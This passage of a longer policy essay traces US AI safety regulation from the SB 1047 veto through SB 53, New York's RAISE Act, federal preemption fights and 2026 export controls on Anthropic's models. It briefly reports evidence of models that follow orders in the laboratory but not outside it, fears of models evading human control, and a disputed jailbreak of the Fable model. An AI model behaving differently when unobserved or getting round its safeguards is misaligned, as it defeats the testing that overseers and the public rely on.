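Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Leaders around the world were following the decision, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and said a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's criteria for choosing which models to regulate.

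The bill selected models by cost and computing power. Newsom thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

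The complaint about basic functions is based on a misreading of the bill. Its main duties applied to the company that trained the model and concerned the model as a whole. A shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. The bill used a model's size and cost to determine whether its developer had to test it, not as proof of danger. The test results then showed what precautions were reasonable.

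Newsom had a better point about cheap models. The agency could not lower the $100 million threshold, so only the bill's whistleblower protection would have covered a model that cost $50 million to train, even if the model could help someone start a pandemic. But the threshold existed to spare small companies, and lowering it to close this gap would have brought in companies Newsom was worried about. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill who writes the newsletter thezvi, recalled that Newsom had warned of its "chilling effect" only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, and suspected that lobbying or presidential ambitions explained the veto, though that is speculation about motives.

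In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom asked a group of experts to help develop new guardrails. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

### The Economist rejects the premise

The Economist opposed the bill in an August editorial, shortly before the final votes. It argued that the bill rested on a "quasi-religious belief" in large-scale catastrophe and that governments should regulate the everyday harms of AI instead, but it approved of the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

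The Economist's editorial dismissed catastrophic risk and therefore opposed the bill, which had no purpose without that risk. This objection applied equally to the original and amended bills, since no change to the thresholds or penalties could have answered it.

"Quasi-religious" describes the people who hold a belief, and they may still be right. The description has some basis in the bill's origins, because the Center for AI Safety has ties to effective altruism, a movement with strong views about the dangers of AI. But The Economist had handled the question more carefully in April 2023, when it weighed forecasters' estimates of the risk. A reader may think those estimates are too low to justify a law, but answering them requires an argument about costs and probabilities.

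Supporting the bill also required a more modest belief than the editorial implied. The bill would have counted a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to a power grid as a critical harm. Someone could think that hackers might use AI for such an attack and still regard stories of rogue superintelligence as nonsense.

The Economist's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with its 2023 leader. The bill's published protocols and annual audits came close to the disclosure and inspections the paper had called for that year, but its reasons then had little to do with catastrophe, and these audits would have covered only catastrophic harms. An auditor who checks whether a model can help make nerve gas learns nothing about whether it discriminates against loan applicants. Still, since The Economist had wanted inspectors in AI companies, it could have asked California to widen the audits.

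The Economist's support for whistleblowers is harder to reconcile with the rest of its argument. The bill protected people who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or a company's failure to follow rules meant to prevent one. If belief in such harm is a kind of faith, there should be little worth reporting. Perhaps The Economist thought the protection would impose almost no burden and would be useful if its own judgment of the risk proved wrong. The same reasoning would support some of the bill's other less burdensome provisions, such as incident reports.

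The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in the same month. The board endorsed the bill because it did not expect the federal government to step in, and it pointed to the growing number of AI researchers and workers who had sounded the alarm.

### The Financial Times asks for better rules

After the veto, the FT's editorial board wrote that AI regulation was worth the effort of getting right. It wanted the bill amended, and suggested that lawmakers "rework and clarify vague rules" (quoted in Omaar, 2024, *California Legislators Are Not Equipped to Rework Their AI Law*). But it also thought that safety rules would be better "hashed out and enacted at a federal level".

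The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, answered in its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024). It agreed that federal rules would be better but argued that Congress was "bogged down in election-year politicking" and that the states could not wait. The United States still had no federal law on the development or use of AI.

A clause in SB 1047 also weakens the case for waiting for federal rules. The act would not have applied where federal law preempted it, so California could have had a law at once and Congress could have replaced it later. Preferring federal rules is a reason to reject such a bill only if a state law would do more harm in the meantime than no law, for instance because other states would pass conflicting ones. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 because it preferred federal rules, but it evidently did not object to every state law on AI, since it supported another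 California bill that would have required companies to label AI-generated content.

Columbia Journalism Review noted that the bill never defined "unreasonable risk". The bill also left most of the technical detail to developers, because testing methods were changing quickly and a law that prescribed them would soon have been out of date. Its standard of "reasonable care" gave companies more certainty than "reasonable assurance" would have, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

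The final text contained at least one muddle that deserved the FT's advice. The bill made developers responsible for certain altered copies of their models, including copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out copies fine-tuned for less, although removing a model's safeguards costs very little. The drafters probably meant to include these cheaper copies.

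*California's AI safety bill is under fire* (Lin, 2024), a guest op-ed in the Los Angeles Times supporting the bill, argued that making it law was the best way to fix such flaws. The FT wanted the bill improved first, which would give opponents another chance to defeat it but spare companies from complying with a faulty version.

Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected from the other side in a letter the FT published in October. She argued that rewriting the rules would not help, because lawmakers did not yet know how harms from AI would arise and develop. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against the incident reports, test records and audits in SB 1047. Those would have supplied some of the missing information.

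It is unclear whether the Journal or Bloomberg took an editorial position on SB 1047. The Journal is committed to free markets, so it likely would have opposed the bill, but that commitment doesn't indicate which argument would have decided its position.

### False claims about the bill

The main objections from The Economist and the FT did not depend on mistakes about which companies the bill covered or what it would do to open-weight models. Other opponents made many such mistakes, and Brookings checked the most common ones against the bill's text.

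| Claim | Who made or promoted it | What the final bill provided |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have to "predict every possible use" of a model | Fei-Fei Li | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse | Y Combinator, a start-up investor | Civil penalties only; even the earlier perjury clause punished deliberate lies, not mistakes |
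| The bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" | Andreessen Horowitz | Fine-tuning counted only above $10 million |
| The shutdown rule would kill open-weight models | Fei-Fei Li | Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled |

Li had some excuse for the claim about shutdowns. An amendment of 20 June had limited the shutdown rule for altered or copied models to those under the developer's control, but the rule still applied to "a covered model" without that limit. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so one might reasonably have feared that open release would become illegal. The August amendments removed the ambiguity.

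Open-weight developers still had grounds for worry. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent copies of their models from causing critical harm. According to Brookings, people could remove the safeguards from the then-leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a model that could help make a biological weapon, whatever safeguards it came with. The bill would have made little difference to the open release of models without dangerous abilities. The burden would have grown as models became more dangerous, though ordinary negligence law might have imposed some of it anyway.

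### Regulating models or regulating uses

Newsom and The Economist both leaned towards regulating what people do with AI, as the FT had in 2023 with its proposal for approving critical uses.

The case for regulating uses starts from the fact that a model's risks depend on what it is used for. One customer may use a model to translate menus, while another uses it to help run an electricity grid. The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 pointed out that the company that trained a model cannot foresee or control everything its customers do with it. A hospital or a bank knows far more about its own risks, and often already has a regulator that understands them. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's self-driving car project, compared AI to a kitchen knife, which can cut an onion or stab a person. He thought governments should try to prevent harmful uses without restricting the technology itself.

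Supporters of regulating models reply that regulating uses works badly for the harms SB 1047 was about. Mass murder is already illegal, and a terrorist who wants to make a pathogen will not be put off by another rule about how AI may be used. Only the developer can test the model before anyone else has access to it, and if the developer publishes the parameters, nobody can take them back. A knife, by contrast, can kill only a few people at a time, and its maker does not need tests to find out what it can do.

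Computing power is a practical threshold because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and only a few companies can afford enough to reach the threshold. Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, two of the main contributors to the 2023 licensing proposal, argued in Lawfare that models trained with much more computing power than any before them might be able to spread persuasive disinformation on a large scale or evade human control. They considered this very uncertain but likely enough to justify regulating those models. Yoshua Bengio wrote in Fortune (2024) that SB 1047's requirements were close to what many leading companies had already promised to do voluntarily. He saw no reason to let them check their own work when makers of medicines and aircraft could not.

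Regulating uses may also cost more, as Dean Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. Ball, a policy writer, backed the veto because he thought the bill tried to do too much. He argued that rules on "high-stakes" uses tend to spread because officials define the term broadly. The American government's list of critical infrastructure, for example, includes casinos and ballparks. Companies bidding for California state contracts already had to document every use of generative AI. SB 1047 would have put its main duties on a handful of rich companies, while rules on uses could bring paperwork to any business that tried something new with AI.

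Which approach works better depends on the harm. Rules on uses work well if a bank's software rejects loan applicants because of their race, since the bank chose to use it, the applicants can complain and a court can compensate them. Such rules are much less suited to a man-made pandemic, because the person responsible may be dead or out of reach and no court can undo the damage. The Economist's preference for rules about everyday harms followed from its doubts about catastrophe. Newsom's reasoning is harder to follow, because he accepted that a catastrophe was possible but asked for the kind of regulation least able to prevent one.

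Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 so that lawmakers could consider audits, whistleblower protections and transparency separately. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after the veto (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

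## 2025: state safety laws and the attempt to block them

SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, required much less of AI companies than the bill he had vetoed, and New York followed with a similar law in December. That year Congress and the White House also tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through a tax bill, then a defence bill and finally an executive order. Editorial boards that disliked state AI laws now had to say whether they wanted federal rules or no rules at all.

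### California's SB 53

Wiener built the new bill, SB 53, around the advice of the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as watered down and reported that technology companies were less hostile than in 2024 but still pushing back quietly. Dean Ball, who had supported the veto, told Transformer he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which also reported that Anthropic had given technical help. In a joint statement published by Newsom's office, Fei-Fei Li, one of the most prominent opponents of SB 1047, and two other leaders of the expert group welcomed SB 53 and praised its principle of "trust but verify".

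The law's main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also says no existing model comes near the computing threshold. These claims conflict, because a company with no such model, finished or in training, would not be a frontier developer under the law.

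A company above both thresholds has to:

- publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year;
- publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, with the results of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger;
- give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns, and refrain from punishing those who do.

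SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, whereas fines under SB 1047 could have risen with the cost of training. For a company that just meets SB 53's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

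The larger change is that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risk and to keep to that description. It does not forbid them to release a dangerous model, and it drops SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements. A company that follows a poor plan has probably complied. According to Brookings, much of the law codifies what the large companies already claimed to do, which helps explain why Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI and Google did not oppose it.

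A written safety promise can still matter if breaking it is illegal. A company breaks no law by quietly dropping a voluntary safety test to beat a rival to market, but under SB 53 the attorney general can take it to court for dropping a test it promised in writing, and an employee who reports the omission may have legal protection.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, since it would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or very large losses. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to ask for changes. She signed the bill in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the amended law's main terms.

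| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Published | Published, with some details left out | Published |
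| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The amendments to New York's law cut the fines by 90% and removed the only provision that could have kept a model off the market. The state kept its reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent within 24, would meet both states' deadlines.

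A Fox News opinion article welcomed the two states' convergence, noting that SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. The change to a revenue threshold also matters for the argument that safety laws crush start-ups, because a young company could conceivably spend $100 million of its investors' money on computing before it had any customers, but it could not have $500 million in revenue without them.

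### The Financial Times: Lex backs New York's bill

The Financial Times' *It is time AI started to play by the rules* supported the New York bill in its original, stricter form. It appeared in June 2025, the week Newsom's experts published their report. The phrase "Lex has learned" shows that the article is from Lex, the paper's column on companies and markets, and is not an editorial.

Lex accepted that such laws had "wrinkles" and might slow innovation, but thought them better than doing nothing, mainly because the risks had increased since Newsom's veto. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown that a powerful model could be cheap to make. Newer models could reason through problems in steps, and companies were racing to build "agents", systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Lex also cited the experts' report, which said that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert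 virologists and that there was growing evidence of models that followed orders in the laboratory but not outside it.

Concern about catastrophic risk clearly affected Lex's recommendation. New York's bill dealt only with mass casualties and very large losses, so a writer who thought those too remote to matter would have had little reason to support it. In 2024, the FT's board had wanted SB 1047 reworked and preferred federal rules. Lex, by contrast, saw "scant likelihood" of meaningful federal rules and was willing to accept state ones.

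Some of the evidence for the bill is weak or counts against it. The comparison with virologists comes from a written test, and a model that answers questions well may still be a poor guide for an amateur in a real laboratory. The DeepSeek example counts against the bill because, if a dangerous model can be made cheaply, a law that covers only developers who spend $100 million will miss it. Newsom made the same complaint about SB 1047. The argument about agents is stronger. Andreessen Horowitz wanted rules to target the people who use models rather than the models, and Lex replied that this "lacks logic" when agents need so little from their users. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip can hardly be held responsible for every step it takes.

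Lex reported that a lobby group founded by Andreessen had proposed exempting any developer with AI revenue of $50 billion or less. The exemption would have covered OpenAI, Meta and Google, leaving almost no developers subject to the law.

Lex also told investors that safety rules were in their interest, citing the former shareholders of Lehman Brothers and AIG as people who had owned part of a systemic calamity. But Lehman's shareholders could lose no more than they had invested, while the financial crisis cost everyone else far more. Investors who weigh only their own losses will therefore want less caution than the public needs, which is a better reason for a law than the one Lex gave.

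### The ten-year moratorium

A month before the Lex article, the House of Representatives had passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. LawAI, a legal research group, noted some disagreement over the clause's exact scope but read it as covering virtually any state or local AI rule. The stated aim was to prevent conflicting laws and give Congress time to write a national framework, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules* warned that without a moratorium the biggest states would set the rules for the rest.

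The clause did not set a national standard or require Congress to write one. Supporting it therefore meant accepting no standard, at least for the time being, even when its backers described it as a step towards a single one.

Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that when Congress overrode state laws on earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, it normally replaced them with a federal rule. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed an act that overrode it but set a federal labelling standard, though a much weaker one. Fu and Phillips-Robins also cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it regulates private companies there itself. A moratorium without any federal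 regulation of AI companies might therefore have failed in court.

In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed at the end of June on a five-year version of the moratorium on state AI laws, but Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day or so and became a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once it was clear that the clause would fail, and other supporters evidently did the same.

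### The defence bill and the executive order

In November, House Republican leaders returned to the idea and considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). The next day Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Block State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

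The backers of that standard had not published a text when LawAI wrote about the attempt, and LawAI suspected that it would resemble the summer's moratorium. Several Republicans objected that Washington was taking power from the states. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* recounts that by early December Steve Scalise, the party's leader in the House, had conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. A separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Blackburn and Josh Hawley were opposed.

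Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that announced a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation and directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with it. Simon, Levi and colleagues (2025) warned in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* that the order raised complex constitutional issues. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one, and Congress had passed no federal AI safety law for SB 53 to conflict with. The order also threatened some of the broadband funding of states with laws the administration disliked.

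At the signing, Trump said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). Taken literally, that describes a licensing agency, but the order did not create one. It also gave developers no safety duties to replace the state requirements it targeted. The single federal standard was still an aim in December 2025, but the pressure on state laws began at once. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, about a week after the order.

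### Bloomberg: the board wants a single rule book

A week before Trump signed the order, Bloomberg's editorial board published *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025). It began with the industry's success, citing about $150 billion in private investment and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade. The board then asked whether it was wise "to put 50 different US statehouses in charge". State legislators had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024, it wrote, and more in 2025.

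The title of the board's editorial calls for a rule book, so the board seems to have wanted a single federal standard in place of state rules, not a moratorium. It is unclear how strict the board wanted that standard to be. Its opening argument is about growth and the number of regulators, not catastrophic risk.

The bill count is accurate enough, but it is a poor guide to the law that companies face. In August 2025 a Vanderbilt University database held 1,065 state AI bills active that year, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), which stressed that very few had become law. Dean Ball, a critic of state regulation, judged in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that the vast majority were harmless and that many merely created committees to study AI. For 2024, Fu and Phillips-Robins count 107 laws in 41 states. Compared with Bloomberg's 600 bills, that suggests fewer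 than one in five passed, although the two sources may have counted differently.

Few of those 107 laws set rules for building frontier models. Twenty-two states had banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented to them. Seventeen had restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with heavy duties for developers, covering decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education, and the state's governor had doubts about it.

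Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of frontier models. Frontier development is a national industry with very high fixed costs, and judging its dangers takes expertise, especially on national security, that the federal government can gather more easily than the states. States have more to offer in areas they already regulate, such as mortgages and schools. So the Bloomberg board had a good case for a single federal safety law, but most of the bills it counted were about other subjects.

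Stopping the states first is also in tension with wanting a federal standard. In the late 1980s food manufacturers lobbied Congress for national nutrition labels because many states were considering their own. Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. Carmakers had similarly accepted national emissions standards in the 1960s, after New York and Pennsylvania began to consider following California. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than one federal rule. A moratorium would remove that fear, and with it much of the industry's reason to accept a federal law. Anyone who wants a single set of rules with real duties should probably let states keep legislating until Congress has written one.

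### Bloomberg's columnists defend the states

Two weeks before the editorial, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2025), in *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*, attacked the plan to revive the moratorium. He wrote that the White House was about to "brazenly" ignore the Senate's 99–1 vote, and that the measure would leave AI's future to a few powerful people in the technology industry. Lee objected to the White House forcing through a measure that the Senate had rejected, while the board wanted rules that only Congress could properly provide, so the two pieces conflict less than they appear to.

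Lee made the distinction himself on 10 December, in a second column, which BusinessWorld reprinted as *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025). He agreed with the board that the patchwork of state laws was "far from ideal" and made AI more complicated and slower to build. But he thought state legislators, who remembered Congress's failure to act on data privacy and social media, had little choice but to act themselves. He was suspicious of "One Rulebook", the slogan of White House AI adviser David Sacks, and pointed out that Sacks promised a federal "framework" but avoided the word "law".

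Lee also challenged the administration's argument about China. Sacks had said that state laws would let China race ahead, yet in the same week the government allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced AI chips there. This is a good reason to doubt the administration's sincerity but a weaker reason to doubt the claim itself, because state laws could still slow American companies even if selling chips to China was also a mistake.

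Lee was concerned about everyday harms, namely chatbots that had encouraged young people to kill themselves and hiring software that might discriminate. His argument did not rely on catastrophic risk. The order, issued the next day, partly addressed his concern. It would leave in place state laws on children and on governments' own use of AI, according to *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025). It gave no such protection to hiring laws or SB 53.

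Another Bloomberg columnist worried that there were no binding rules anywhere. The day before the editorial, Parmy Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, reported a conversation with Rishi Sunak, who had organised the first AI safety summit in 2023 as Britain's prime minister. Sunak told her that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were volunteering to let British researchers test their models. The main weakness of his position is that companies can stop volunteering, a gap that SB 53 partly fills.

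### The Journal and The Economist

Of the four boards, only Bloomberg's had a clear position on preemption in 2025. It is unclear whether the Journal's board took one, or what it thought of SB 53. Its free-market views are consistent with either supporting or opposing preemption, and they don't determine what should replace state laws. Reason, a libertarian magazine, wanted Congress to override state laws because big companies can afford to comply with many sets of rules and start-ups can't, but it also wanted a "nationwide regulatory framework" to give developers clarity. Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, two Republican congressmen who usually vote against regulation, opposed preemption as federal overreach.

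Reason's argument about start-ups fits Colorado's law better than SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. The argument would also be a reason to include that exemption in a federal law rather than to have no federal law.

The Economist returned to the subject in July 2025 with a leader on the economics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a briefing on the race between the laboratories. In the briefing's headline, it said that the race left "no time to fuss about safety". If that is right, it is an argument for a safety law, because a company that slows down alone to run more tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a law that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. It is not clear that The Economist drew this conclusion.

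The leader was about what superintelligence might do to growth, jobs and wealth. A government could respond to those changes with taxes and welfare payments, without passing a law like SB 53. Taking superintelligence seriously as an economic prospect is therefore consistent with the paper's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024.

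## January to early July 2026: Washington controls the release of models

At the end of 2025, President Trump was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Six months later his administration was deciding who could use the newest American models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The first clash was over military contracts, and the second came after Anthropic built a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

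### The Journal on the Anthropic ban

On 27 February Trump barred Anthropic from federal contracts because the company would not relax its safety rules to allow automated surveillance and military strikes. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board condemned the ban the same day. Raw Story's *'Needless display of brute punishment'* (2026) reports that the board accepted that the Pentagon could drop a supplier, reasoning that a firm that sells the armed forces a missile should not argue over where they aim it. The board objected to the government punishing Anthropic beyond dropping it as a supplier.

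The editorial's deciding argument was rivalry with China. The board thought that the Pentagon needed all the AI help it could get and that the People's Liberation Army was the winner. AlterNet's *'China wins'* (2026) quotes the opening, in which "the Communists must be cheering in Beijing". The board does not weigh catastrophic risk in any of the quoted passages.

The editorial was about what the government buys, so it is weak evidence of the Journal board's views on government control of what companies release. It is unclear whether the board took a position on any of the events that followed.

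### Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers have not yet discovered or fixed. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to a small group of companies, many of them providers of critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed $100 million to the effort, called Project Glasswing.

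No law required the limited release of Mythos, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that the next company might choose differently. It proposed giving regulators the power to test models before release and hold back any that crossed a defined line, while leaving developers free to train whatever they liked. It also cited reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks, despite the careful, limited release.

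Bloomberg's editorial board responded on 24 April with *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), which opens by praising Anthropic's handling of the model as "exactly the kind of public-spirited process that one would hope" for. The headline presents the quarrel between the company and the government as the danger. The emphasis differs from that of the board's December editorial, which began with investment and growth. But the board could praise voluntary restraint whether it wanted a law or thought one unnecessary. It is unclear whether it took a position on the June order or the export controls.

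The Financial Times column *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, from the same weeks, predicted that no regulation would follow. It argued that societies take decades to notice the harm a technology does, and that companies then fight the rules. A scientist showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and cigarettes remained legal and kept killing people long after researchers had linked them to cancer. The column also argued that voters were not interested, noting that Sam Altman had drawn a third as many Google searches in a month as the Liverpool footballer Mo Salah. It called the 2023 pause letter a "now forgotten appeal" and said it had never become an election issue anywhere.

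Within two months the government had forced a model off the market. The column was right that Congress would not pass a law in time, but it had assumed that regulation needs public pressure and a long record of harm. National-security officials can act on a threat that most voters have never heard of.

### From early access to a "voluntary framework"

As late as March, the White House had published a policy framework meant to keep Congress from overseeing frontier development and to override state laws on it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the White House's later change of mind to Mythos. By early May, Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national-security testing. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, director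 of the National Economic Council, said on 6 May that the White House was considering a process that would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

In *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) agreed that AI lacked government oversight but argued that Washington was the wrong place for it and Britain a better one. Britain does have the expertise. *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, a June news report in The Economist, calls Britain's AI Security Institute the world's leading body for testing new models. But the same report describes how American export controls locked the institute out along with everyone else. Britain can examine American models only as long as the American government lets it, so it could advise on their release but hardly control it.

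The executive order Trump signed on 2 June called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models about a month before release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Hassett's comparison with medicines did not fit the order as written, because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug and the order gave nobody the power to block a model's release.

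CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the section ruling out a licence also created much of what a licensing system would need. Once officials have a model a month before release, they know what it can do and can ask for changes. A company can refuse, but it must then consider what other powers the government holds, and the government used one of them ten days later.

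### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in the second week of June. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, it was about as capable as Mythos Preview. A few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, a version of Fable without its strict safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* discusses this call alongside the events of 12 June.

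At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic, reportedly told the administration that Amazon had found one in Fable. The White House adviser David Sacks said that the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which rival models could also find. A source at the company told The Economist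 that officials had tested the model before release and raised no national-security concern. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper, thought the technique mainly helped defenders.

The government had grounds to fear Mythos, the model underlying Fable. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that the general in charge of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos broke into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. That claim and Anthropic's can both be true, because a model may be extremely dangerous without its safeguards while a particular jailbreak restores little of its dangerous ability. Whether the June order was justified depends on how much of Mythos's ability the jailbreak gave Fable users, and nobody published an agreed measure of that.

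The legal basis was also new. Export controls normally cover goods and technology that someone sends to a foreigner. A Fable customer receives answers but not the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented application of these laws to the mere use of a model. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

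The order formally required Anthropic to get approval before letting foreigners use its models. Because the company could not separate foreigners from Americans, it needed that approval to sell the models to anybody, so the export rule worked as a release licence.

### Fable returns and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic altered its safeguards, and the model returned on 1 July. In a statement quoted in *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the order of 2 June did not require the department's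 approval.

OpenAI had meanwhile accepted limits without a formal order. On 26 June it confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. The treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that the controls on Fable only continued the February quarrel, as many people had suspected.

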